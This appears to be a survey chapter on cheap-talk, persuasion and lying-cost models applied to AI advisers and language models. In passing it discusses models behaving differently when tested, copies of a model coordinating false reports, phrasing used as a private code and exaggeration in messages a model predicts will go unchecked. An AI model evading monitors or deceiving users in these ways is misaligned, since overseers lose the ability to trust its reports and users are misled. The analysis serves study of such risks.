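Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, give the receiver a certified sample of past recommendations, each paired with the true state. The sender's policy binds only some of the time, and the receiver never learns when, but she can still judge whether the sender's advice is worth following from the overall record of what it recommended in each state. The result assumes that the sender can't influence the sample and that the same process generates its behaviour afterwards. A pre-release test of a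 language model could supply such a sample, unless the model behaved differently when tested.

### Checking one expert against another

A second expert can take the place of commitment. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021), Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou let two experts with the same preferences each choose an investigation in public, see its result in private and report to a decision-maker. Neither can commit to reporting truthfully. If both choose the same investigation, they see the same result, so a false report by one of them produces a mismatch. The decision-maker doesn't know who lied or what the true result was, so the response to a mismatch must never leave a liar better off. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists when the experts have chosen the investigation that a committed expert would want, which makes truthful reporting an equilibrium.

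With two prosecutors, the judge can acquit whenever the reports differ. Both prosecutors then choose the test with a 3/7 false positive rate, report its results truthfully and get their 60% conviction rate, so the judge again gains nothing. Two advisers who share the same bias would instead choose to learn the exact state and report it, which gives the client everything he wants. In both cases, cross-checking produces the same outcome as commitment would, whether or not that outcome helps the receiver.

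This equilibrium protects only against an expert who lies alone. If both prosecutors call an innocent defendant guilty, their reports match and the judge convicts. Two copies of one trained model might do this without agreeing to, because they respond to the same facts in the same way. Timing also matters. Atakan and colleagues cite work by Krishna and Morgan in which complete honesty is an equilibrium if fully informed experts speak simultaneously but not if they speak in turn.

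With three informed senders, the receiver doesn't need a punishment. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2024) note in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* that she can act on whatever state the majority reports. A sender can't change the outcome if the other two are honest, so honesty is an equilibrium whatever the senders want, though again they could gain by lying together.

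### A sender who knows less

The main subject of Arieli and colleagues is another substitute for commitment, which is to limit what the sender learns. They imagine a seller with an artwork that is equally likely to be an original, a fake that even experts would struggle to spot, or a fake that an expert would recognise. If there is no sale, both sides get 0. If the buyer buys, the payoffs are:

| The artwork | Seller | Buyer |
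|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Good fake | 1 | −5 |
| Obvious fake | −5 | −5 |

The seller loses from selling an obvious fake because it would probably damage her reputation later. If she is an art expert, she wants to sell both originals and good fakes, and will describe them the same way. A buyer who trusted her would lose 2 per purchase on average, so he never buys and both get 0.

Now suppose she knows from her supplier whether the piece is a fake but can't tell a good fake from an obvious one. Selling a fake would then bring her −2 on average, so she no longer wants to. She says truthfully whether the piece is original, the buyer buys only originals, and each side gains 1/3 on average. Arieli and colleagues prove that in games where the receiver has two actions, a limit on the sender's information that makes the sender better off never makes the receiver worse off.

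This works because the seller has her own reason to avoid some sales. It wouldn't help with the prosecutor, who wants a conviction whatever he knows. A designer who withholds information from an artificial agent can expect more honesty only if the agent's goal agrees with the user's on average across the cases the agent can no longer tell apart.

### Language models in the persuader's role

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play the prosecutor and the judge in words, with the same 30% prior. To commit the prosecutor to its strategy, the researchers copied the parts of its instructions that shaped the strategy into the judge's instructions. A search procedure then improved both sets of instructions in turn, without retraining the models. The method reproduced the theory's results in the classic examples. The models, which had already been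 through safety training, had trouble hiding or blurring facts. To speed up the search, the researchers had another language model score how well each message obscured the truth, and the model that wrote the message revised it in response.

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues dropped the binding rule. Their persuader merely announces how honest it is, for example by telling a car buyer to assume that it lies about bad cars 80% of the time, and then explains the resulting probabilities. In 1,000 scenarios where the persuader knew the listener's payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 won agreement 98% of the time with explicit calculations and 38% with emotional appeals and other rhetorical tactics. When it had to infer the payoffs, the figures were 89% and 74%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 51% to 95% after being trained to imitate about 1,700 successful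 conversations by the larger model.

In theory the announcement should achieve nothing, because a persuader that isn't bound by it can claim any rate of honesty it likes. The listeners, which were also language models, appear to have believed it anyway. In a separate test on listeners who had been told about Bayesian persuasion, correct arithmetic persuaded them 80% of the time, arithmetic irrelevant to the decision 75%, and wrong arithmetic 56%. He and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage comes from calculations making an argument sound authoritative. They didn't test whether listeners would keep believing such announcements over repeated dealings.

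In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter persuader with reinforcement learning. The reward was how far a listening model moved towards the persuader's side on a seven-point scale of support for a claim. Over three rounds of argument, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also rose with two listeners that the persuader had not trained against, in one case from 1.34 to 1.67. Cheng and You say their framework focuses on truthful persuasion, but the reward contains no term for truth. The persuader is told the state before it writes, and the listener stays fixed during training. A prosecutor learns to say "guilty" about everyone under these conditions, so the experiment is better evidence of how trainable persuasion is than of what commitment does.

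The choice of listener during training also matters. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports training three small models against either a listener told to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule or a mixture of listeners, many of whom depart from it. Training on the mixture produced better persuaders against almost every type of listener, and all three models then outperformed the larger GPT-5-mini. In the original example, only Bayes' rule protected the judge, by ensuring that the prosecutor's rule left her no worse off than hearing nothing. Listeners who reason badly lack that protection, so a persuader that learns from them can leave them worse off than if they had heard nothing.

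## An adviser who pays for lying

Commitment, a second expert and limits on information all leave the sender's preferences as they are. A trainer might instead change those preferences with a lying cost, which economists use to represent fines, the effort of forging evidence or a guilty conscience. If the cost grows with the square of the gap between message and truth, the biased adviser's payoff becomes

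adviser: −(a − s − b)² − k(m − s)²

where m is the figure she names and, as before, s is the true figure and a is the client's choice. At k = 0 the game is cheap talk again. The client's payoff doesn't change.

### How far she exaggerates

A share of savings can't exceed 1, which complicates the answer. So suppose first that the adviser reports a number with no upper or lower limit, such as a firm's profit or loss next year in millions of dollars. The client wants his estimate to equal the actual profit, and the adviser wants it to be 0.12 higher.

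Suppose she always overstates by the same amount, d, and the client always subtracts d. If she names m, he chooses m − d, so her payoff is

−(m − d − s − b)² − k(m − s)².

At her best message, a small change in m makes no difference to this payoff, which requires

−2(m − d − s − b) − 2k(m − s) = 0.

The client's subtraction is correct only if that best message is s + d. Putting s + d in place of m leaves 2b − 2kd = 0, so

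d = b/k.

| With b = 0.12 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Her report when the profit is 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| The client's estimate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Her loss from his estimate | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Her lying cost | 0.0144 | 0.0036 |

The client learns the exact profit in both cases, although every figure the adviser gives him is false. If she told the truth at k = 1 and said "0.50", he would subtract 0.12 and conclude 0.38, and her loss would double from 0.0288 to 0.0576. If she said "0.74" to get the estimate she wants, the lying cost alone would be 0.0576. By the definitions used so far, she lies every time without misleading him, and an honest report would leave him with a false belief.

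Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, prove that if the state has no upper limit, then for a broad class of payoffs and any k above zero there are equilibria in which the adviser exaggerates but the listener can still infer the exact state. If the state can't fall below zero, the overstatement is zero at the lowest state and rises towards b/k as the state increases. With k = 1, it reaches 90% of b/k at a profit of 0.17.

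A larger k shrinks the exaggeration, but no finite k removes it, because the penalty is squared and very small lies are barely penalized. If the penalty were instead c times the gap, and the client took her at her word, her first bit of exaggeration would gain her 2b per unit and lose her c per unit. She would then tell the exact truth whenever c was at least 2b, or 0.24 here. A fixed penalty of b² for any false figure would also work, but the trainer would have to catch errors of every size.

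The adviser's own total loss is b² + b²/k, so she gains if her conscience becomes stricter (a higher k) and the client knows it.

### When the scale has a top

With savings, the adviser eventually runs out of higher numbers to claim. Kartik (2008) shows in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that full revelation then fails for every k, at least if advisers with higher states never make lower claims. In the equilibria he focuses on, advisers with low states still reveal them through inflated figures, while those with high states all claim the maximum.

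With b = 0.12 and k = 1 again, Kartik's equations put the dividing line at about 0.83. An adviser just below it says "0.95", and the client works out the true share. Everyone above it says "1", and the client chooses 0.92. An adviser at the line is indifferent, because the higher share she gets by saying "1" is offset by the bigger lie it requires.

| With b = 0.12 | States revealed exactly | Client's expected loss |
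|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, two intervals | none | 0.0352 |
| Lying cost, k = 1 | below 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| Lying cost, k = 4 | below 0.95 | 0.00001 |

The client's typical error falls from 19 percentage points under cheap talk to 2 when k = 1. The penalty for lying also helps when the bias is 0.3, where the client can learn nothing from cheap talk but learns every state below 0.60 at k = 1.

Lying costs also weaken the case for letting the adviser decide. Without them, at a bias of 0.04, the client's loss is 0.0016 if the adviser decides and 0.0132 if he relies on cheap talk. A lying cost of k = 1/4 reduces the loss from relying on her advice to 0.0003. Kartik proves that when k is at least 1/4, advice is better for the client than delegation for every bias below 3/16, and his numerical results extend this to larger biases.

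When k is small, the group claiming the maximum can be large enough to split. Kartik assumes a language with many ways of making the same claim, such as "the share is 1" and "you should believe that the share is 1". Both carry the same penalty, so choosing between them is cheap talk, and advisers can use the choice to show which part of the upper range the true share is in. As k approaches zero, the intervals from the cheap-talk model cover almost the whole scale. If a trainer penalises the figure but ignores the phrasing, advisers can therefore still use the phrasing as a private code.

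### Clients who believe the figure

A client who subtracts nothing from the adviser's report believes the exaggerated figure. If the profit is 0.50 and k = 1, he hears "0.62" and believes it, which is just what the adviser wants. At k = 1/4 she would say "0.98", and his estimate would be higher than the 0.62 she wants.

That calculation assumes trusting clients are so rare that the adviser ignores them. Suppose instead that a fraction f of clients believe whatever she says, and she can't tell which ones. Her payoff is now an average over the two kinds of client, and the same steps as before give an overstatement of

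b/(k + f).

With no lying cost, the overstatement becomes b/f, the result that Kartik and colleagues derive. If one client in ten is trusting, the adviser overstates by 1.2, ten times her bias. The other nine clients subtract 1.2 and learn the truth. The trusting client ends up 1.2 too high, far above what the adviser would like, and her dislike of that outcome stops her from exaggerating more. Each trusting client does worse when there are fewer of them.

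Kartik and colleagues also consider a stock analyst who cares only about the average response of the whole market. She exaggerates by the same b/f, and this time gets exactly the average response she wants, however few investors believe her. In the cheap-talk model, a bank would gain by removing its analysts' bias, since the bias only makes their advice vaguer. When some investors are trusting, the bank may prefer to keep the bias. Kartik and colleagues take this as a reason for the law to separate research from investment banking, which would protect trusting investors without affecting those who already discount what analysts say.

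Under the formula, the overstatement can also depend on the client used in training. If an agent is trained with a simulated client that always believes its reports, f is 1 and the overstatement settles at b/(1 + k), or 0.06 when b = 0.12 and k = 1. A sceptical user who knew b and k, but not how the agent was trained, would expect an overstatement of 0.12 and subtract too much.

### An adviser who can't lie but can be vague

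As k grows without limit, the adviser stops giving false figures. She may still be able to say something true but imprecise, or say nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why this freedom might help her very little.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000. The seller knows which and can prove it at no cost. Buyers compete, so the price equals the car's expected value given what they have heard. If every seller stayed silent, every car would sell for $2,500, so the owner of a $4,000 car would prove its value. The remaining cars would then be worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of a $3,000 car would prove its value too. That would lower the average to $1,500, and the owner of a $2,000 car would do the same. Only the owner of a $1,000 car would stay silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's car is worth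 $1,000. Economists call this process unravelling.

A vague claim doesn't hide a car's value from a sceptical buyer either. The buyer reads "worth at least $2,000" as "worth $2,000", because the owner of a better car could have made a stronger claim.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has information to withhold. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would affect only the share price. He explained that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

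Suppose half of the car sellers don't know what their cars are worth and can't prove their ignorance. Their cars are worth $2,500 on average, which raises the price buyers will pay a silent seller. In equilibrium, informed owners of $3,000 and $4,000 cars prove their value, and everyone else stays silent and receives $2,167. The informed owner of a $1,000 car gains $1,167 by passing as uninformed, while the uninformed sellers lose $333 each on average. If only a fifth of sellers were uninformed, silent sellers would receive $1,750, and informed owners of $2,000 cars would prove their value too.

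This matters for artificial advisers because they often don't have the answer. When a model gives no figure, the user may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the figure or left it out.

Unravelling also needs buyers who draw the sceptical conclusion. Suppose instead that they take "at least $2,000" to mean that the three values it allows are equally likely, and pay $3,000. If sellers can make only "at least" claims, each does best with the strongest true one:

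| True value | Claim | Price | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | at least $1,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | at least $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | at least $3,000 | $3,500 | $500 |
| $4,000 | at least $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

Every claim is true, and buyers overpay by $750 on average. If sellers could lie to equally trusting buyers, they would all claim $4,000 and the average overpayment would be $1,500. A perfectly enforced ban on lying therefore removes only half of the harm to these buyers.

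### Whether people bear such a cost

Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) tested whether people give up money to avoid lying. One participant, the sender, knew how much two options would pay each player and sent the other participant, the receiver, a message saying which option would earn the receiver more. The receiver, who didn't know the payoffs, then chose an option. In three versions of the game, the sender could gain by naming the wrong option. Gneezy also had other participants choose between the same payoffs without sending a message.

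| Sender's gain | Receiver's loss | Lied | Took the money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

Many people who would have taken the money evidently wouldn't lie for it. Gneezy also argued that people weigh a lie's consequences, since they lied less when lying did more harm. In *Would I lie to you?*, Hurkens and Kartik (2008) propose more simply that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives a rough estimate of the share of people who would lie among those who wanted the money: 55%, 40% and 58%. Hurkens and Kartik find these data consistent with the same share in all three cases, and their own experiments didn't rule this out. If they are right, k is effectively zero for some people and enormous for others, and few people shade the truth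 by a moderate b/k.

Other experiments remove the second player. Participants roll a die in private, report the result and receive more money for a higher number, so nobody can catch an individual liar. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. When the top report paid $1, they typically took home 62 cents, and would have averaged about 50 cents if everyone had been honest. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. In the die experiments, people also reported the second-best result more often than chance would produce, which suggests that some of them told smaller lies than they could have.

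That pattern would fit a cost that grows with the size of the lie, as in the adviser's payoff. But further experiments by Abeler and colleagues, with more than 1,600 people, suggest that such a cost is not the whole explanation. In one, participants drew either a high-paying or a low-paying result from an urn. When the researchers raised the chance of a high draw from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied about a low draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. The gap between a low draw and a high report was the same in both cases, so a cost based only on that gap predicts no change. Participants also overstated less when the researchers could see the true draw. Abeler and colleagues tested a wide range of explanations and ruled out all but two, both of which combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. The wish to look honest fits the urn result because a high report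 arouses less suspicion when high draws are common.

So human honesty is at best a partial precedent for a trained penalty for lying. The term k(m − s)² takes the same value whether or not anybody is watching, but a trainer can apply it only to messages whose truth someone can check. Checking one message in twenty and multiplying the penalty by twenty gives the same average penalty as checking every message, but only if the agent can't predict which ones the trainer will check. If it can, it has a reason to be honest in those and exaggerate in the rest.

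### What a penalty on false statements leaves free

In an extension of his model, Kartik lets the sender stay silent or name a range, and assumes no penalty for silence or for a range that includes the truth. For senders who always want to be taken for the highest type, he finds equilibria in which they still name inflated figures, because the receiver reads any vaguer message in the least favourable way.

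*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. A sceptical customer would ask which models the chart leaves out. The fund adviser could do something similar by quoting last year's excellent return and omitting the two bad years before it. Her statement is true, so m − s is zero and the penalty is zero for any k. An agent trained with such a penalty still gains from a higher share, and it can try to raise that share by choosing which true things to say.

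A trainer could instead penalise the client's error, by replacing k(m − s)² in the adviser's payoff with k(a − s)². This penalty covers selective truth, because it depends on what the client does and not on how the adviser persuaded him. Her ideal share becomes s + b/(1 + k), which shrinks her bias, but her words are cheap talk again. With b = 0.12 and k = 4, her bias falls to 0.024, which allows five intervals and leaves a client who understands the game with an expected loss of 0.0079. His expected loss is 0.0352 with no penalty, and 0.00001 if the same k applies to false figures.

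The error penalty better protects clients who trust too easily, but the trainer must know what they concluded as well as what was true. The car seller who says "at least $2,000" and collects $3,000 incurs no penalty for the statement, but would incur one for the buyer's mistake.

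## Learning algorithms in the adviser's place

The human advisers in the earlier models know how a client will read each message. A program that learns by trial and error starts without that knowledge, and also without a language if its messages are arbitrary symbols. Early results suggested that programs with conflicting interests wouldn't develop one.

In *Emergent communication through negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network knew only its own values for the items. When the networks earned only their own share and could exchange only strings of symbols with no preset meaning, they mostly sent a single symbol and reached 75% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% when they couldn't communicate. When each network earned the sum of both rewards, they reached 99%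 using the symbols. Cao and colleagues saw this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge.

But a useless channel doesn't show that the networks failed to learn, because babbling is always an equilibrium. Theory also predicts silence only when interests differ enough, which in the adviser's game means a bias of at least 1/4. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) cites a later exception, in which neural networks communicated despite a bias in a version of the adviser's game set on a circle. Nobody had worked out the equilibria of that version, so there was no benchmark for how much the networks should have revealed. More recent work puts learning programs into the original game, which has one.

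### A table of estimated payoffs

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the adviser with a tabular Q-learner, one of the simplest reinforcement learning programs. In their main simulations, the state is the share that is best for the client, and it takes one of 21 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The program also has 21 messages, none of which means anything at first. It keeps a table of 441 entries, one for each pair of state and message. The entry Q(s, m) estimates the payoff from sending message m in state s.

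In each round the program receives the state, sends a message, receives a payoff and moves one entry slightly towards that payoff. If the entry was −0.020 and the payoff is −0.040, a learning rate of 5% changes the entry to −0.021. The other 440 entries do not change.

The program chooses messages by a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each message proportional to

exp(Q(s, m) / τ).

The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose one message has an estimated payoff of −0.01 and another −0.02. At a temperature of 1 the program picks between them almost evenly, at 0.01 it picks the better one 73% of the time, and at 0.0001 it practically always does. The temperature starts high and falls towards 0.0001, so the program experiments a lot early on and very little later. Throughout, it also sends a completely random message once in every thousand rounds.

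In the main model, the client doesn't learn. He knows the program's current probabilities and responds to each message by choosing the average of the states that could have produced it. He can't tell whether a particular message is an experiment. He also doesn't try to influence what the program learns, which is reasonable if he is one of many clients.

The program is not in the position of the prosecutor who commits in advance, even though the client adjusts to every new version of it. This is because each update uses the payoff a message earns from the client's existing reply. The update doesn't account for how sending that message more often will change the reply, or how the new reply will affect the payoff in other states.

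### Shared interests

With no bias, full revelation is best for both sides, but babbling is still an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues show that the program always leaves it. Suppose the program babbles, so the client answers every message with 0.5. In state 0.2 the program's loss is then 0.09. If by chance the program sends one message twice as often in state 0.2 as in any other state, the client's reply to that message falls to 0.486. This lowers the program's loss from sending the message to 0.082 in state 0.2 and raises it to 0.098 in state 0.8. The program therefore sends the message more often in state 0.2 and less often in state 0.8. Both changes lower the client's reply further, and the message comes to mean "low".

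The same process breaks up most other uninformative arrangements. According to Calvano and colleagues, the program can settle only on equilibria with three features:

- The states that share a message are next to each other.
- The middle state, 0.5, has at least one message to itself.
- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

The middle state, 0.5, is special because the client's reply to an unused message is exactly right there. Only random experiments produce unused messages, and experiments are equally likely in every state, so the client answers 0.5.

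These conditions guarantee that the client learns a minimum amount. With 21 states, the least informative arrangement they allow reveals 0.5 and the state on each side of it exactly, then puts the remaining states on each side into groups of two, three and four. The client's expected loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so the client still gets 98% of the gain from full revelation. This minimum percentage rises towards 100% as the states become more numerous and closer together.

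In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the program captured between 98.0% and 99.5%. In runs that started from full revelation, it abandoned it and captured between 98.5% and 99.7%.

The reason is experimentation. Suppose the program sends the honest message 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. A client who hears the message for 0.1 has to allow for experiments, so he chooses

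0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

By the same calculation, the client answers the message for 0 with 0.10, which is exactly right for state 0.1, so the program earns more in that state by sending the message for 0. Near the top of the scale, it gains by exaggerating upwards in the same way. States near each end come to share messages, and this can persist after most of the experimentation has stopped because it is itself an equilibrium. The program learns to exaggerate even though nobody in this game gains from a misinformed client. Lowering the temperature very slowly nearly always avoids the problem.

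### Why no equilibrium lasts under a bias

When the states are separate points, a bias matters only if it exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states). Calvano and colleagues prove that above that level, if the program keeps experimenting a little, it has zero probability of settling near any equilibrium, including all the partition equilibria of the 1982 model. They also prove that the program could settle only near an equilibrium, so it never settles.

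Suppose the bias is 0.1 and, in equilibrium, the program sends one message for states up to 0.30 and another for the rest. The client answers these messages with 0.15 and 0.675. The other 19 messages are unused, so he answers them with 0.5. In state 0.40, the program does best with a reply of 0.5. It eventually learns by experimenting that an unused message produces that reply, and the equilibrium then starts to break down.

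With shared interests, the program benefits from sending an unused message when the state is 0.5. When it starts doing so, the client's reply stays at 0.5 and nothing else needs to change. With a bias of 0.1, the program benefits from sending the message when the state is 0.40. Once it does, the client's reply falls from 0.5 towards 0.40, which removes the program's reason for sending the message.

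An equilibrium could avoid unused messages if the program sent several messages interchangeably for each group of states. But such an equilibrium breaks down in the same way as babbling, because a small chance difference in how the program uses two equivalent messages grows until they mean different things.

In the work of Gordon and colleagues, repeated best responses led to the most informative equilibrium, but a shared ordering gave unused messages a meaning. The model of Calvano and colleagues has no such ordering, so the client learns nothing from an unused message.

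### One turn of the cycle

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the program always ended up cycling. It grouped the high states under one or more stable messages. For states below a cutoff, its messages nearly revealed each state, but their meanings kept changing. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

In a simplified turn with a bias of 0.1, each low state might start with its own message, "A" for state 0 and "C" for state 0.1. The client answers A with 0 and C with 0.1.

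In state 0 the program does best with a reply of 0.1, so it learns to send C. The client now receives C in states 0 and 0.1, and its reply to C drops to 0.05. That reply is too low for the program in state 0.1, where it does best with 0.2, so it switches to the message for state 0.2. The program shifts to higher messages in other low states in the same way.

Meanwhile, the program sends A only in random experiments, so the client's reply to A drifts from 0 to 0.5. In state 0.4, the program learns that A now brings exactly the reply that is best for it. It switches to A from its old message, which it had begun to send in lower states too. The client's reply to A then settles near 0.4. The program now sends C only in state 0, so the client answers C with 0, and the program again has a reason to move up.

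High states don't join in because they have few or no higher states to imitate, and sending an abandoned message brings a reply of 0.5, which is far too low for them.

### Why both sides gain

Averaged over the final policies of 1,000 runs, both the program and the client did better than in the best equilibrium of the static game. Suppose that at a bias of 0.1 the program sends the same message for all states from 0.60 upwards, and the client can work out every state below that. His expected loss is 0.007, compared with 0.030 in the two-message equilibrium above. In the real cycle, the client learns somewhat less at any given moment because some of the low states share messages.

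The program's expected loss equals the client's plus b², just as the human adviser's did, so more informative messages reduce both losses by the same amount.

The program does better than any equilibrium would allow because it isn't in equilibrium. At every moment it could earn more in some states by sending a different message, but it takes time to discover which. That delay works a little like commitment, and a biased adviser who could commit would be completely honest. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a platform such as Airbnb, which recommends prices to hosts, could therefore earn more by letting a learning program choose its recommendations than by working out the best equilibrium itself.

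The evidence for this gain comes from simulations, whereas the instability result is a theorem. The gain also depends on how fast the designer lowers the temperature. Lowering it slowly leads to full revelation when interests agree, but makes the program increasingly worse off when they conflict. A designer who doesn't know which case applies can't choose a speed that suits both.

### When the client learns too

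Few clients could know all 441 of the program's probabilities, so Calvano and colleagues extend their theorems to a client who learns from experience how to answer each message. The results hold as long as he learns faster than the program, by a margin that keeps growing over time, so that he has in effect always adapted to the program's current behavior.

They leave open what happens if he falls behind. They conjecture that the program would over-correct against replies he had already begun to change, and that the cycles might then widen or collapse into babbling. In the extreme case, he never updates and always takes each message to mean the state it originally stood for. At a bias of 0.1, the program would learn to send the message for a state 0.1 higher, and he would end up 0.1 too high almost every time.

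Condorelli and Furlan study the case in between, where both sides use the same kind of learning table and learn at the same rate. Garrido-Merchán explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that this is harder to analyse because a learner can treat the other player as part of a fixed environment only while that player isn't learning. No general theorem ensures that two such programs will settle, but they always did in Condorelli and Furlan's main simulations.

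| | Calvano and colleagues | Condorelli and Furlan |
|---|---|---|
| States | 21 | 6 |
| Client | Knows the program's current policy | Learns at the same rate as the program |
| Experimentation | Falls, but never stops | Fades to zero |
| Result under a bias | Endless cycling | Usually a partition equilibrium |

With six states, full revelation stops being an equilibrium at a bias of 0.1, and above 0.3 the only equilibrium is babbling. Between those values, the two programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. At a bias of 0.12, for instance, the most informative equilibrium reveals state 0 exactly, groups 0.2 with 0.4, and groups the top three states. As the bias rose, the programs tended to switch to the second most informative equilibrium shortly before the most informative one ceased to exist. They revealed everything only when the bias was almost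 zero, even though full revelation is an equilibrium below 0.1.

The difference in how the studies handle experimentation probably explains much of why these programs settle. Once experiments stop, nobody sends an abandoned message, so the client's reply to it no longer drifts to 0.5 and the adviser has no reason to start using it in any state. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the adviser three spare messages, it learned to avoid the redundant ones, and the client's replies gave it no reason to go back to them. But the two studies also differ in how the client behaves, and neither isolates the cause. More experimentation during training moved Condorelli and Furlan's programs closer to the best equilibrium, whereas slower cooling hurt the biased program in the other study.

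A learning client can also end up worse off than if he had ignored every message. This can't happen to a client who knows the current policy, because he can always choose 0.5. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, Condorelli and Furlan found that the client did worse than under babbling and the sender did better. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect it is related to ties between the client's best choices.

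Neither kind of program is a good model of people. Condorelli and Furlan note that people playing this game in laboratories commonly reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, while their programs revealed no more than that equilibrium allows.

### Whether the program can lie

Messages such as A and C have no ordinary meaning, so the program can inform the client but can't lie to him. It can still deceive him under Sobel's test. When it first sends C in state 0, the client chooses 0.1, although A would have led him to the correct answer.

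These results show that a program trained only for its own payoff can become informative without any training in honesty, but they don't show that its messages deserve trust. The meanings of the messages can change, and a client has to follow those changes to stay informed. A client who learned that A meant 0 and then stopped paying attention would be wrong by 0.4 after the turn described above.

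Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which each message had a natural meaning, so that "0.1" stood for state 0.1. To give the program an incentive to use these meanings, they either penalized it slightly for departing from them or had some clients take every message literally. The same general patterns appeared, and the program tended to use the natural meanings. Calvano and colleagues see this as good for naive users, who would find the messages easier to understand.

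The result is less reassuring when the adviser is biased. The paper doesn't report how often the messages were literally true, but in the cycle, the program sends messages in lower states that belong to higher ones. When it sends "0.1" in state 0, the message is literally false, and a client who believes it gets a share that is too high. A pretrained language model already uses words with their ordinary meanings, so it can make such false statements from the first round.

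## Language models as biased advisers

Unlike the learning programs in the last section, language models start the adviser's game with a language, and their developers have usually trained them to be honest in ordinary conversation. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had such models play the biased adviser without training them in the game.

### The test

Each prompt contained the true state to six decimal places and the model's bias and payoff rule. The model sent one short message to a receiver, who then chose an action between 0 and 1. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt was neutral, a second included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and a third included the statement that "accurate and honest communication is important". Every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 random states.

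The researchers began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They collected 39,569 messages, including those from some further experiments. The averages below exclude Llama because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

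After the models had sent their messages, a statistical program called a decoder learned which messages tended to go with which true states. Its estimate of the state stood in for the client's choice, since no client read the messages as they were sent.

### How much the messages revealed

To score the messages, the researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins. Picking out one of 20 equally likely bins takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The score is

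(bits that the client's choice gives about the state's bin) / 4.32.

A score of 1 means the choice always identifies the bin, and a score of 0 means it gives no information about the bin. For example, in the two-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.12, a message of "low" or "high" gives 0.79 bits of information about the bin, for a score of 0.18.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Average of the models |
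|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always much more than any equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.12, they scored four and a half times the equilibrium figure. Telling them to maximise their payoff, rather than to be honest, made a negligible difference.

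### The state plus the bias

The models usually sent a bare number equal to the state plus the bias, such as "0.62" when the state was 0.50 and the bias 0.12. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports came within 0.002 of this sum. A third of the reports at this bias answered the prompt that stressed honesty, so at least 98% of the replies to that prompt must have been that close too. With no bias, the models reported the state.

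The pattern held less closely at larger biases. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's median loss implies that the decoder typically missed the state by about 4 percentage points. A model that added its bias to some reports but not others would produce errors like this. In the best equilibrium, the client typically misses by 19 points.

Whether "0.62" is a lie depends on whether it is a report or a recommendation. As a report of the state, it is false. But the receiver also has to choose a number, and as a recommendation for that choice, "0.62" accurately states what the adviser wants. The prompts didn't specify which was meant. In either case, a receiver who knows the bias and the adviser's habit of adding it can subtract 0.12 to recover the state.

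### Ability and inclination

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out how to be strategically vague. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them that equilibrium messages name intervals and gave them the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, but left them to work out the boundaries. The researchers then counted how often a message named a correct interval containing the true state.

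Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

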